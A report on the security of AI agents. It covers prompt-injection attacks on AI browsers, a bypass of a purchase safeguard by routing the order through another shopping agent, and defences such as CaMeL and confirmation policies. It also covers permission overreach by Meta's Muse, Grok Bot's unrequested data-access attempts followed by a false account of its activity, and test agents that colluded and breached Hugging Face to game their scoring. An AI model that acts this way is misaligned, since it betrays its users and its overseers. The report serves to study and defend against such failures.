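- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out.

Separate tools often didn't meet all three conditions. In the electricity example, the deep research tool read suppliers' websites but had no household bills to leak. A bundled agent finds the bills in the mailbox, reads the suppliers' pages and fills in forms on the web, so it meets all three conditions in one ordinary task. An email connector that can both read and send can meet them by itself, because anyone can email the user.

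The third condition is hard to close off because an agent can leak data just by opening a web address, which can carry the data to whoever owns the site. Anthropic therefore allowed Claude's web-reading tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and in July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

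An attacker who wants to cause damage rather than steal data needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and can take actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests, in which a planted email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

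### What agents do to browser security

Since 1995, browsers have defended against hostile websites with the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another, even if both are open at once or one is embedded in the other. Someone can therefore visit an unsafe site in one tab while logged in to a bank in another. An agent that reads and types into both pages can carry data between them despite this policy.

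Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026 (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built harmless test websites and checked what each agent could read and do.

| Product | Reads content embedded from another site? | Types into web pages? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Researchers carried out data theft |
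| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Preconditions only |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Preconditions only |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | Preconditions only |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after a switch to Agent Mode | Agent had less access |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | Agent read other open tabs freely |
| Brave Leo | No | No | Agent had less access |
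| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | Agent had least access |

In Atlas, an outer page stole the contents of a page embedded in it, and an embedded page stole the contents of the page around it. The second attack is more worrying in practice, because many sensitive sites don't let other sites embed them, whereas ordinary pages often embed advertisements from strangers.

The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had enough access for the same theft, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner had no working prompt injection to trigger it. They hadn't tried to develop a sophisticated one. In their basic test, they told each agent to follow the instructions on a page. Atlas complied and the other three refused.

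That test is easier for an attacker than a real hijacking, in which the user gives no such order. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a complete prompt injection. That is a fair objection to using the study to estimate how often attacks succeed. But the study examined what protects users after an injection has succeeded, and in four of the seven products the same-origin policy no longer protected them.

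Some products had further weaknesses. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, so a successful attacker could do almost anything there. In a confused-deputy attack, an attacker could also use an agent to submit a form on another site where the user was logged in.

Several agents also mixed up information from different sites in their chat history, which creates a risk even without an injection. An agent that has read a fake bank page might later give the user the fraudster's phone number as the bank's.

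These results describe early 2026 versions, and OpenAI has since closed Atlas. Microsoft partly funded the work through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the more restrictive. Still, other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents often moved data between sites even when nobody was attacking them. They built a version of the policy for agents into an open-source browser and reported only a small slowdown. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits also recommended extending the policy to agents.

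Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". The study recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's public guidance is worded more mildly. It advises caution and singles out Claude for Chrome.

### Attacks on finished products

Two security companies went further than the Washington study and demonstrated complete attacks. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Infosecurity Magazine, June 2026) describes a test in which LayerX asked six agents to win a puzzle game on a web page. The game rewarded wrong answers, so the agents learned that normal rules didn't apply. The last step was to copy login details from the user's private code repository, where LayerX had put them for the test. All six agents copied the details and passed them to the attacker.

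The vendors responded very differently, according to LayerX:

| Vendor | Product | Date of LayerX's report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed the problem |
| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Released a patch that failed |
| Perplexity | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | Browsers of the same names | 30 October 2025 | Did not reply |

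LayerX, which sells browser security, showed that the attack was possible on all six products, but it gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so its test does not show how reliably the attack worked. The dates also show that LayerX tested versions several months older than those on sale in June. It suggests that agents ask for confirmation before reading data in a logged-in account, not just before sending it.

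In August 2026 the security company Zenity presented more than 20 problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Zenity found Atlas the best protected but still got past its defences. In one demonstration, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page made the agent send all of the user's WhatsApp contacts an invitation to sign up too, so the attack could spread from person to person.

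In another case, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from buying a tablet on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete the order, and Rufus did. A safeguard on one agent is of limited use if that agent can get another agent to take the blocked step. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year.

### Training agents to resist

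Providers' most common defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker, a model rewarded for successful prompt injections. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the target agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to improve the injection and repeats the process several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked.

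This search for weaknesses, called automated red teaming, found attacks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and some that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can see reasoning that the company hides from the public. But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't judge how much the training helped.

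Training also doesn't guarantee protection against attacks the model has not seen. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a November 2026 paper on defences for agents, cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks by adapting to them. One was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen argues in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem, because it sets no clear limits on whose instructions an agent should follow.

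The best recent results are nevertheless very good. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in "auto mode", in which automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval.

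Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But the attempts repeated 72 scenarios, so the true rate could be higher. The test also covered coding agents rather than assistants such as Dots or Claude Duet. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

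Asking the user to approve each step is a weak alternative. In a study that Anthropic published alongside the attack test, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. People who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, but a system that misses 11% of dangerous commands also needs another safeguard.

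### Removing one of the conditions

A provider can also accept that some injections will succeed and limit the harm they can do. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, though a hostile page can still distort ChatGPT's answer. Willison approves of the design because fixed rules enforce it, rather than another model that an attacker could also fool. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief.

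Lockdown Mode makes an agent less useful, because one that can't freely contact outside sites would probably struggle to book the room in Leeds. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode is not meant for everyone and recommended it for people whose work or data puts them at higher risk.

Other restrictions remove access to private data. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent browsed without the user's accounts. Claude for Chrome blocked some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google limits Chrome's agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome selects those sites, or whether a hostile page could influence the selection.

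Atlas also had a "watch mode", which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Willison (2025), *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, describes trying it on the code-sharing site GitHub and on a banking site. On both, Atlas kept working after he switched to another application.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design by researchers including Edoardo Debenedetti and Ilia Shumailov, gives agents something like the separate channels that protect databases. It divides the work between two models:

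1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails or web pages. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a price. It has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions it finds.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against security rules.

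For the Leeds booking, the program might get the quotes, extract the totals, choose the cheapest room under £900, and fill in that venue's form. A hostile line in a quote could change the price that the second model extracts, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the mailbox, because the planning model never receives that line.

The same separation makes the agent less flexible. The original agent dropped Station Hotel when its booking page showed a limit of 16 people. With CaMeL, the planning model would have to allow for such a limit before the agent opened the page.

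In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised sub-agents. Their security test covered office work, Slack, banking and travel, with 949 attacks for each model and setting. The table also shows how many ordinary tasks each model completed without CaMeL and without an attack.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
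|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 67.6% | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Older models gain the most from CaMeL. GPT-5.5 blocked every attack without it, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling the model immune, because adaptive attackers have broken every leading model in large tests. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may partly reflect limited ability, since a model that fails most ordinary tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's.

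On a separate test of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. That is a large drop for a commercial product, although it should shrink if better models write better plans. Shumailov also co-wrote this study, so he was evaluating a design he had helped create.

In every attack that got through, the main agent put text from an untrusted source into its request to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent treated the whole request as coming from the user. This weakness is a concern for products such as Dots, which can hand work to Codex and ChatGPT Work. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately cannot fully protect a group of them if any tool returns untrusted data. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send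 each other instructions and data separately. No attack in the test succeeded against it, but it lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL protects an agent's plan better than the data the agent relies on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, a July 2026 paper, tested attacks that plant false data, such as a forged price or address, rather than new instructions. Against agents running on GPT-5.2, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL, 25.0% with CaMeL but no security rules, and 23.1% with its normal rules. Strict rules reduced the rate to zero, but complete rules are much harder to write for real tasks than for a benchmark. For example, a rule against paying anyone whose details came from a web page would stop a fraud, but also the Leeds booking.

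### From a success rate to a risk

A user whose agent faces many attacks can be at high risk even if each attack is unlikely to succeed. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, the chance over 100 attacks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
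|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The top row shows the rate for a filter that catches 95% of attacks. Willison says vendors often advertise this figure, and he calls it a failing grade in web security. To keep the risk that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds at 1%, an agent would need to resist 99.99% of attacks.

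These numbers count attacks rather than pages, and an agent may read thousands of harmless pages before it meets a hostile one. Little is known about how often this happens. IlSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco* reports that Google found 32% more malicious content in public web archives in February 2026 than in November 2025, but the increase doesn't show how common such content is. The article also says the first large-scale attacks on agents outside the laboratory date from late 2025 and included attempts to get past advertisement checks.

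Real attacks aren't independent either. If an agent resists an attack once, it will probably resist an identical copy, so 100 copies are less dangerous than the formula suggests. A determined attacker instead tests different versions until one succeeds, then sends that one.

For a provider, the number of users matters more than whether attacks succeed independently of one another. If one in a thousand of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work met one hostile page each week, and 1% of those attacks succeeded, attackers would hijack about 350 agents a week, even though each user's weekly risk would be only one in 100,000.

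### Can providers manage a risk they can't remove?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that the attacks may never be fully mitigated, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

OpenAI argues for releasing agents despite the risk because it can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. It says it can search for new attacks with more computing power and better knowledge of its models than outsiders have, watch for attacks across all its users, and update everyone's agent at once. Willison remains sceptical of browser agents but likes the central monitoring. Monitoring can't help the first victims of a new attack, but it should leave attackers less time to reuse the same method.

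Willison objects that security differs from ordinary reliability. A bridge that withstands 99% of storms may be badly built, but it meets the storm that breaks it only by chance. An attacker deliberately looks for weaknesses, so even a rare one matters once someone has a reason to find it.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people. Mass attacks need cheap, repeatable methods, so a provider that quickly blocks each method can keep most users reasonably safe, much as spam filters do. A journalist, a company's finance director or anyone else worth targeting individually can't rely on that, because an attacker may save a new method to use only on them. For these users, it makes more sense to remove one of the three conditions than to rely on the model to resist attacks.

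OpenAI also advises all users to keep agents logged out where possible and to give them narrow tasks. It warns against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". An always-on agent that watches the inbox has very similar instructions.

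## Do agents keep to the permissions their users gave them?

Agents mostly stay within their software permissions, but those permissions often allow more than users realise. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Meta's agent Muse could read private Signal messages through permissions people had granted during setup. Providers make agents ask for confirmation before important actions. This prevents many mistakes, but only if the agent asks when it should and the user reads the request.

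### What the user meant, said and allowed

A user's intention, their instructions and the agent's permissions can all differ. In the Leeds booking, the organiser wanted the agent to read three quotes from venues. She told it to check the quotes already in her email, and the connector let it read the whole mailbox. If the agent searches for "quote" and opens a letter from her health insurer, it stays within its permissions and arguably follows her instruction, but she never meant it to read that letter.

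Ordinary software can enforce only the permission, so the model has to infer the rest from the wording of the request, earlier decisions and common sense. Permissions also tend to outlast the task. If the organiser connects her mailbox for one booking in January, the agent will still have access in June unless she disconnects it.

A user may have good reason to complain about an agent even if the company correctly replies that the agent used only the access the user had granted.

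### How providers limit their agents

The most familiar control is asking the user to confirm an action. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before it finalised anything that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. For Dots, OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy, with instructions on when the model must stop and get approval.

Providers also forbid some actions outright. ChatGPT agent was supposed to refuse to gamble, buy regulated goods or transfer money between accounts. The Indian Express reports that Claude Duet is not allowed to trade stocks or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. A ban protects users who would have approved the action without thinking, but it can fail if it relies on the model's training. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as account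 transfers. One version of its predecessor, Operator, had refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks.

All four products run on a separate computer in the cloud, so a harmful command the agent runs there doesn't damage the user's own laptop. The provider can also restrict what that computer sends out. At launch, ChatGPT agent's terminal could download images and certain datasets but couldn't send files to a website. But a separate computer doesn't protect the accounts the user has connected, because the agent can still delete an email or send money from that computer.

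With hidden credentials, the software stores the password and enters it when needed, so the agent never sees it and cannot reveal it if hijacked. When Muse pays for something, a payment service called Link gives it a card number that works only once. Neither measure stops an agent that is already logged in from misusing the account.

In automatic review, a second system checks what the agent proposes to do. Dots use a protocol called Auto-review, in which another model can block certain commands and tell the agent not to try anything similar. This works only if the agent accepts the refusal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, did so in none.

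OpenAI also tested the reviewer by editing records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the words in which the user had approved it. The reviewer generally caught these actions, but it did somewhat worse when the user's authorisation was ambiguous, which a person would also find hard to judge.

The table compares the four products, using OpenAI's and Meta's own documents and, for Duet, The Indian Express.

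| Product | When the user is consulted | Passwords and cards | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Before purchases, emails and similar actions | User took over the browser to log in | Monitors and filters for prompt injection |
| Dots | Before purchases and certain messages | Can use logins from a password manager | Second model reviews certain commands; another system monitors for misbehaviour |
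| Muse | Before emails, purchases and other sensitive actions | Uses logins without seeing them; one-time card numbers | Separate agent checks everything that leaves Muse's computer |
| Claude Duet | Preview before messages and payments; approval for each purchase | Uses logins without seeing them | One classifier reviews other actions; another stops it sharing card and ID numbers |

### How often do confirmations fail?

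In OpenAI's 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. Two versions of Operator had scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI thought the 91.0% score understated the agent's performance because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. For the most serious actions, the agent asked before all financial transactions, all changes to who could see a document, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

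OpenAI gave its 2026 models a harder test in realistic workplace software. It used ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions to cause mistakes, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without the confirmation policy.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
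|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

(Some category rates are higher than the overall rate, presumably because only some tasks gave the model a chance to spend money or leak data.)

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. Astra made far fewer mistakes even without it, so the policy had less to correct, and it made no real difference to data leaks. Better training seems to have prevented most of the mistakes that Sol needed written instructions to avoid. Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in about one in 23 cases. The rate in everyday use should be much lower, because OpenAI chose situations that were likely to go wrong.

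An always-on agent also has to detect when its permissions change. OpenAI ran 49 tests in which something changed partway through a task, such as the user withdrawing permission. Dots behaved correctly in 45 of them, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. That is a good result, but the sample is small, and the true failure rate for explicit changes could be as high as 16%.

Dots did worse when they had to remember which permission belonged to which task. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks and often changed what was allowed without saying so, so the dot had to work this out from business records and earlier decisions. Dots went moderately beyond their authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Most of these were lapses a reasonable user might not strongly object to, such as carrying information from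 one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI found no severe cases. The test did not go beyond ten intervening tasks, a number that a personal agent may handle in a morning.

OpenAI's human testers found that dots generally resisted prompt injection but didn't always handle sensitive disclosures carefully enough or ask for permission when they should. OpenAI then changed the confirmation policy and reports that this reduced the problems in the scenarios it retested. In some of those scenarios, the user had told the dot never to ask for permission.

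### How Meta designed Muse

Meta presented Muse as a safe agent for people with no technical experience. Each user's Muse has its own cloud computer, which Meta calls the Secure VM (virtual machine). According to Meta, no other user's agent can reach it. Users choose which apps to connect and how much access Muse gets. For example, they can let it read email but not send it.

A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same cloud computer but apart from Muse. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel checks anything Muse tries to send out against the policies already in force. If no policy allows it, Sentinel asks the user. Muse can't override the decision.

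David Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged that the design technically allows Meta to look inside users' VMs, although the company's rules forbid it. Meta plans a later version, the Confidential VM, that will encrypt everything with a key only the user holds.

Before launch, Meta's staff tested Muse under the name Hatch. According to Mathrubhumi, pre-launch tests showed that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails. Meta still released the product in September.

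### What Reuters found

Reuters read more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things the company's AI agent, Muse, had done without being asked (*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, The Straits Times). One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she hadn't knowingly given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones.

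Other employees received messages that seemed to belong to somebody else. During a chat about fishing, tides and weather, Muse told one man, who had never discussed banking with it, that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. Another employee reported that Muse had offered to write to a seller about collecting a coffee table, then said it had probably drawn on someone else's conversation, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*.

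One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another found that Muse had signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200. Meta had promised that Muse would check with the user before making a purchase, so if the Airbnb report is accurate, that control failed.

Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could access Signal messages on other people's devices. When asked to read the messages, Muse did so on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, but an iPhone blocked the request. The tests did not show how often Muse read Signal messages unprompted.

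Muse read Signal messages after the phone had decrypted them, which it has to do before its owner can read them. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse didn't break Signal's encryption, which protects messages on their way between two devices.

### Permissions outside the connector settings

Meta tells users on its privacy page that they set permissions "per connector", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. But Muse can also get into apps through permissions that users grant on the phone or computer itself during setup, and those can cover every app on the device.

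On Android, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications, which usually contain the sender's name and some of the text. On the Mac, it combined screenshots with accessibility tools, which Apple built to let people with disabilities operate a computer through other software. Someone might grant these permissions to get help with a spreadsheet, and Muse could then use them to read a private chat in another window.

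The cloud computer probably couldn't have prevented this. Meta says the Secure VM keeps users' agents apart and Sentinel controls what Muse sends out, but the Signal messages came in from the user's own device through access the user had already approved.

Apple said in October that it would add controls over what Mac apps can read. On 16 November it released a test version of macOS that separates accessibility access from broader control of the computer and adds permissions meant for agents. Reuters judged that the update effectively blocked the method its testers had used on the Mac. But IBTimes UK reports that permissions people had already granted stay in effect, so existing Muse users may need to withdraw theirs. Google said it was considering changes to Android but noted that users must deliberately grant access to notifications. Signal has since blocked screenshots of its app.

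### Meta's reply and the open question

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. He attributed many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts to hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and said Meta had already dealt with them. Some of the false messages contained invented Bitcoin balances. Meta also said its employees use different versions of Muse from the public to test unreleased features.

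The last point may explain some of the employees' complaints, but it doesn't explain the Signal findings, because people outside Meta reproduced those. "Isolated" is also hard to assess because Meta hasn't said how many of its staff use Muse every day. Two dozen posts would be very few if most of them did.

Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances belonged to real customers or whether Muse had invented them. If they were real, data had leaked between accounts, which the Secure VM is supposed to prevent. If Muse invented them, the fault was in the model, and the separation between users may have worked as intended. Exact figures such as $2,722.58 don't settle the question, because a model can invent precise numbers too.

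Hallucination is plausible because the Bitcoin balances were invented and, according to El Destape's *La grave falla interna en la nueva inteligencia artificial de Meta*, a member of Meta's AI team said Muse's hallucinations tend to involve money or security. But in late September a team member had described a similar complaint as a temporary glitch that was fixed the same day, and the employee with the fishing chat posted his in November. Meta could probably resolve the matter by comparing the messages with its own records, but outsiders can't make that comparison.

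### Grok Bot's 31 requests

SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI, promised in *Introducing Grok Bot* (August 2026) that its Grok Bots "only come back when something needs your approval". On 17 November, the security company NewCore claimed that two Grok Bots had tried 31 times in five days to open its employees' work accounts without being asked.

According to NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), the company's agents reach those accounts through a gateway that holds each request until the owner approves it by phone. Requests expire after three minutes. The gateway stopped all 31 requests, so the bots read nothing.

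The first bot's requests prompted NewCore to set up a second one on another account and use it normally. According to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*, the employee finished his last conversation with the bot at 4:14 p.m., and at 7:46 the next morning his phone showed a request from the bot to open his calendar. Requests for Gmail, Slack, Notion and GitHub followed.

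The employee had turned down four specific offers from the bot, including a morning summary and a nightly count of code changes. Press reports overstated this by saying that he had told it four times to stop. The bot replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins", as quoted in Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. It didn't say it would stop checking his accounts. SpaceXAI's servers started those checks separately, and nothing he said in the chat could switch them off. His wishes were fairly clear, but the product had no setting that matched them.

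When the employee asked what the bot had done overnight, it said it had done nothing. According to NewCore, the background checks were probably missing from the history the model could see, so the false answer may not have been deliberate. Even so, asking an agent what it did is a poor way to find out, and a log kept by separate software is more reliable.

NewCore sells the gateway that stopped the requests, so it benefits from alarming customers. Its own logs are the only record of the 31 attempts, and no outsider appears to have checked them. The employees had connected these apps to the bot themselves, so the attempts were "unauthorised" partly because NewCore requires the owner to approve every request. Without such a gateway, the bot could probably have read the data unnoticed.

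The evidence that the background checks exist is better. SpaceXAI's support staff told NewCore that the checks were a built-in feature with no off switch. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* reports that NewCore contacted the support staff on 4 November and that a switch appeared eight days later. SpaceXAI's product updates confirm that team administrators can now turn the feature off, but it remains on by default. The company didn't reply to questions from the technology site Ars Technica, so its explanation comes only from support staff, as relayed by NewCore.

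An agent that can read an account can also disclose what it reads. According to Cybernews, a technology executive who had connected Grok Bot to his bank discovered in October that it had posted his banking details in a company Slack channel.

### Do people supervise their agents?

Confirmations and NewCore's gateway both rely on someone making a real decision. Anthropic found in its usage records that people approved about 93% of the requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. It also found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each.

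Most of the requests were probably fine, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, is stronger evidence of it. In that experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is close to the rate at which users approve ordinary ones. Paid testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at risk, but the small gap suggests that many people weren't reading the commands they approved.

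Even an agent that asked its users before every dangerous action would prevent only about one in seven of these actions if the users behaved like those testers.

People may supervise personal agents better than coding agents. A request to pay the City Library £864 is easier to judge than a line of code, and people tend to notice when they are about to spend money. But an always-on agent asks for approval while the user is at work or asleep, and someone who glances at a phone during a meeting can't easily check the details.

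### How often should an agent ask?

Suppose an always-on agent takes 60 actions a day and its user needs 20 seconds to consider each one. Approving every action would take 20 minutes a day, and the user could do many of the tasks faster by hand. If the agent asked only before the three actions that spent money or contacted other people, approvals would take one minute a day, and the user might read each request before answering it.

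Providers are letting agents ask for permission less often, with changes such as Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's December update to Dots. This is reasonable if the agent still asks before payments and messages. But carrying a permission over from one task to the next is risky, because the approval may not cover the new task. In the Dots tests, dots lost track of this more often as the number of tasks grew.

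Microsoft argues that the important controls should be outside the agent's reach, and that adding approvals doesn't make a system as safe as it can be. Instructions can't guarantee that an agent will follow them. By that standard, the fingerprint or face scan in ChatGPT Wallet is a stronger control than the Dots confirmation policy, because the payment can't go through without the user, whatever the model does.

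However, asking users to confirm payments and outgoing messages would not have prevented the two main privacy problems, in which Muse read Signal messages and Grok Bot tried to open calendars and mailboxes. Asking them to confirm each read would cover these cases, but an agent may read hundreds of items a day, and its user would soon approve them all without looking.

Narrower permissions are a better way to stop agents from reading things their users don't want them to read. NewCore's gateway, for instance, gives an agent access for one task instead of indefinitely. The Leeds organiser could let her agent see only emails from the three venues, and only until it had made the booking.

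Such limits are harder to apply to an always-on agent, because it can't spot an expiring electricity contract in an inbox it isn't allowed to read. Some people will decide that the help isn't worth the exposure. The security specialist Hed Kovetz would like an agent to pay his bills, but he told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he doesn't trust any agent on sale with his email or bank details. Others could start by giving the agent access to something less sensitive, such as a calendar, but not to their messages. On a phone or laptop, they would have to check the device's own permissions as well as the agent's list of connected apps.

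## What do unauthorized actions during laboratory tests show?

Today's models sometimes break clear limits to finish a task they can't finish by permitted means. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI took unauthorised action against real organisations, and some broke into those organisations' systems. Most of the tests used hacking tasks and weakened safeguards, so the results don't reliably show how often a personal agent would do the same.

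### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

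OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Many of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

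OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. The company had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on this test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that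 OpenAI never intended to release, and 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their runs would be scored, rather than to find answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have passed with the flag it already had.

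Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board joined in.

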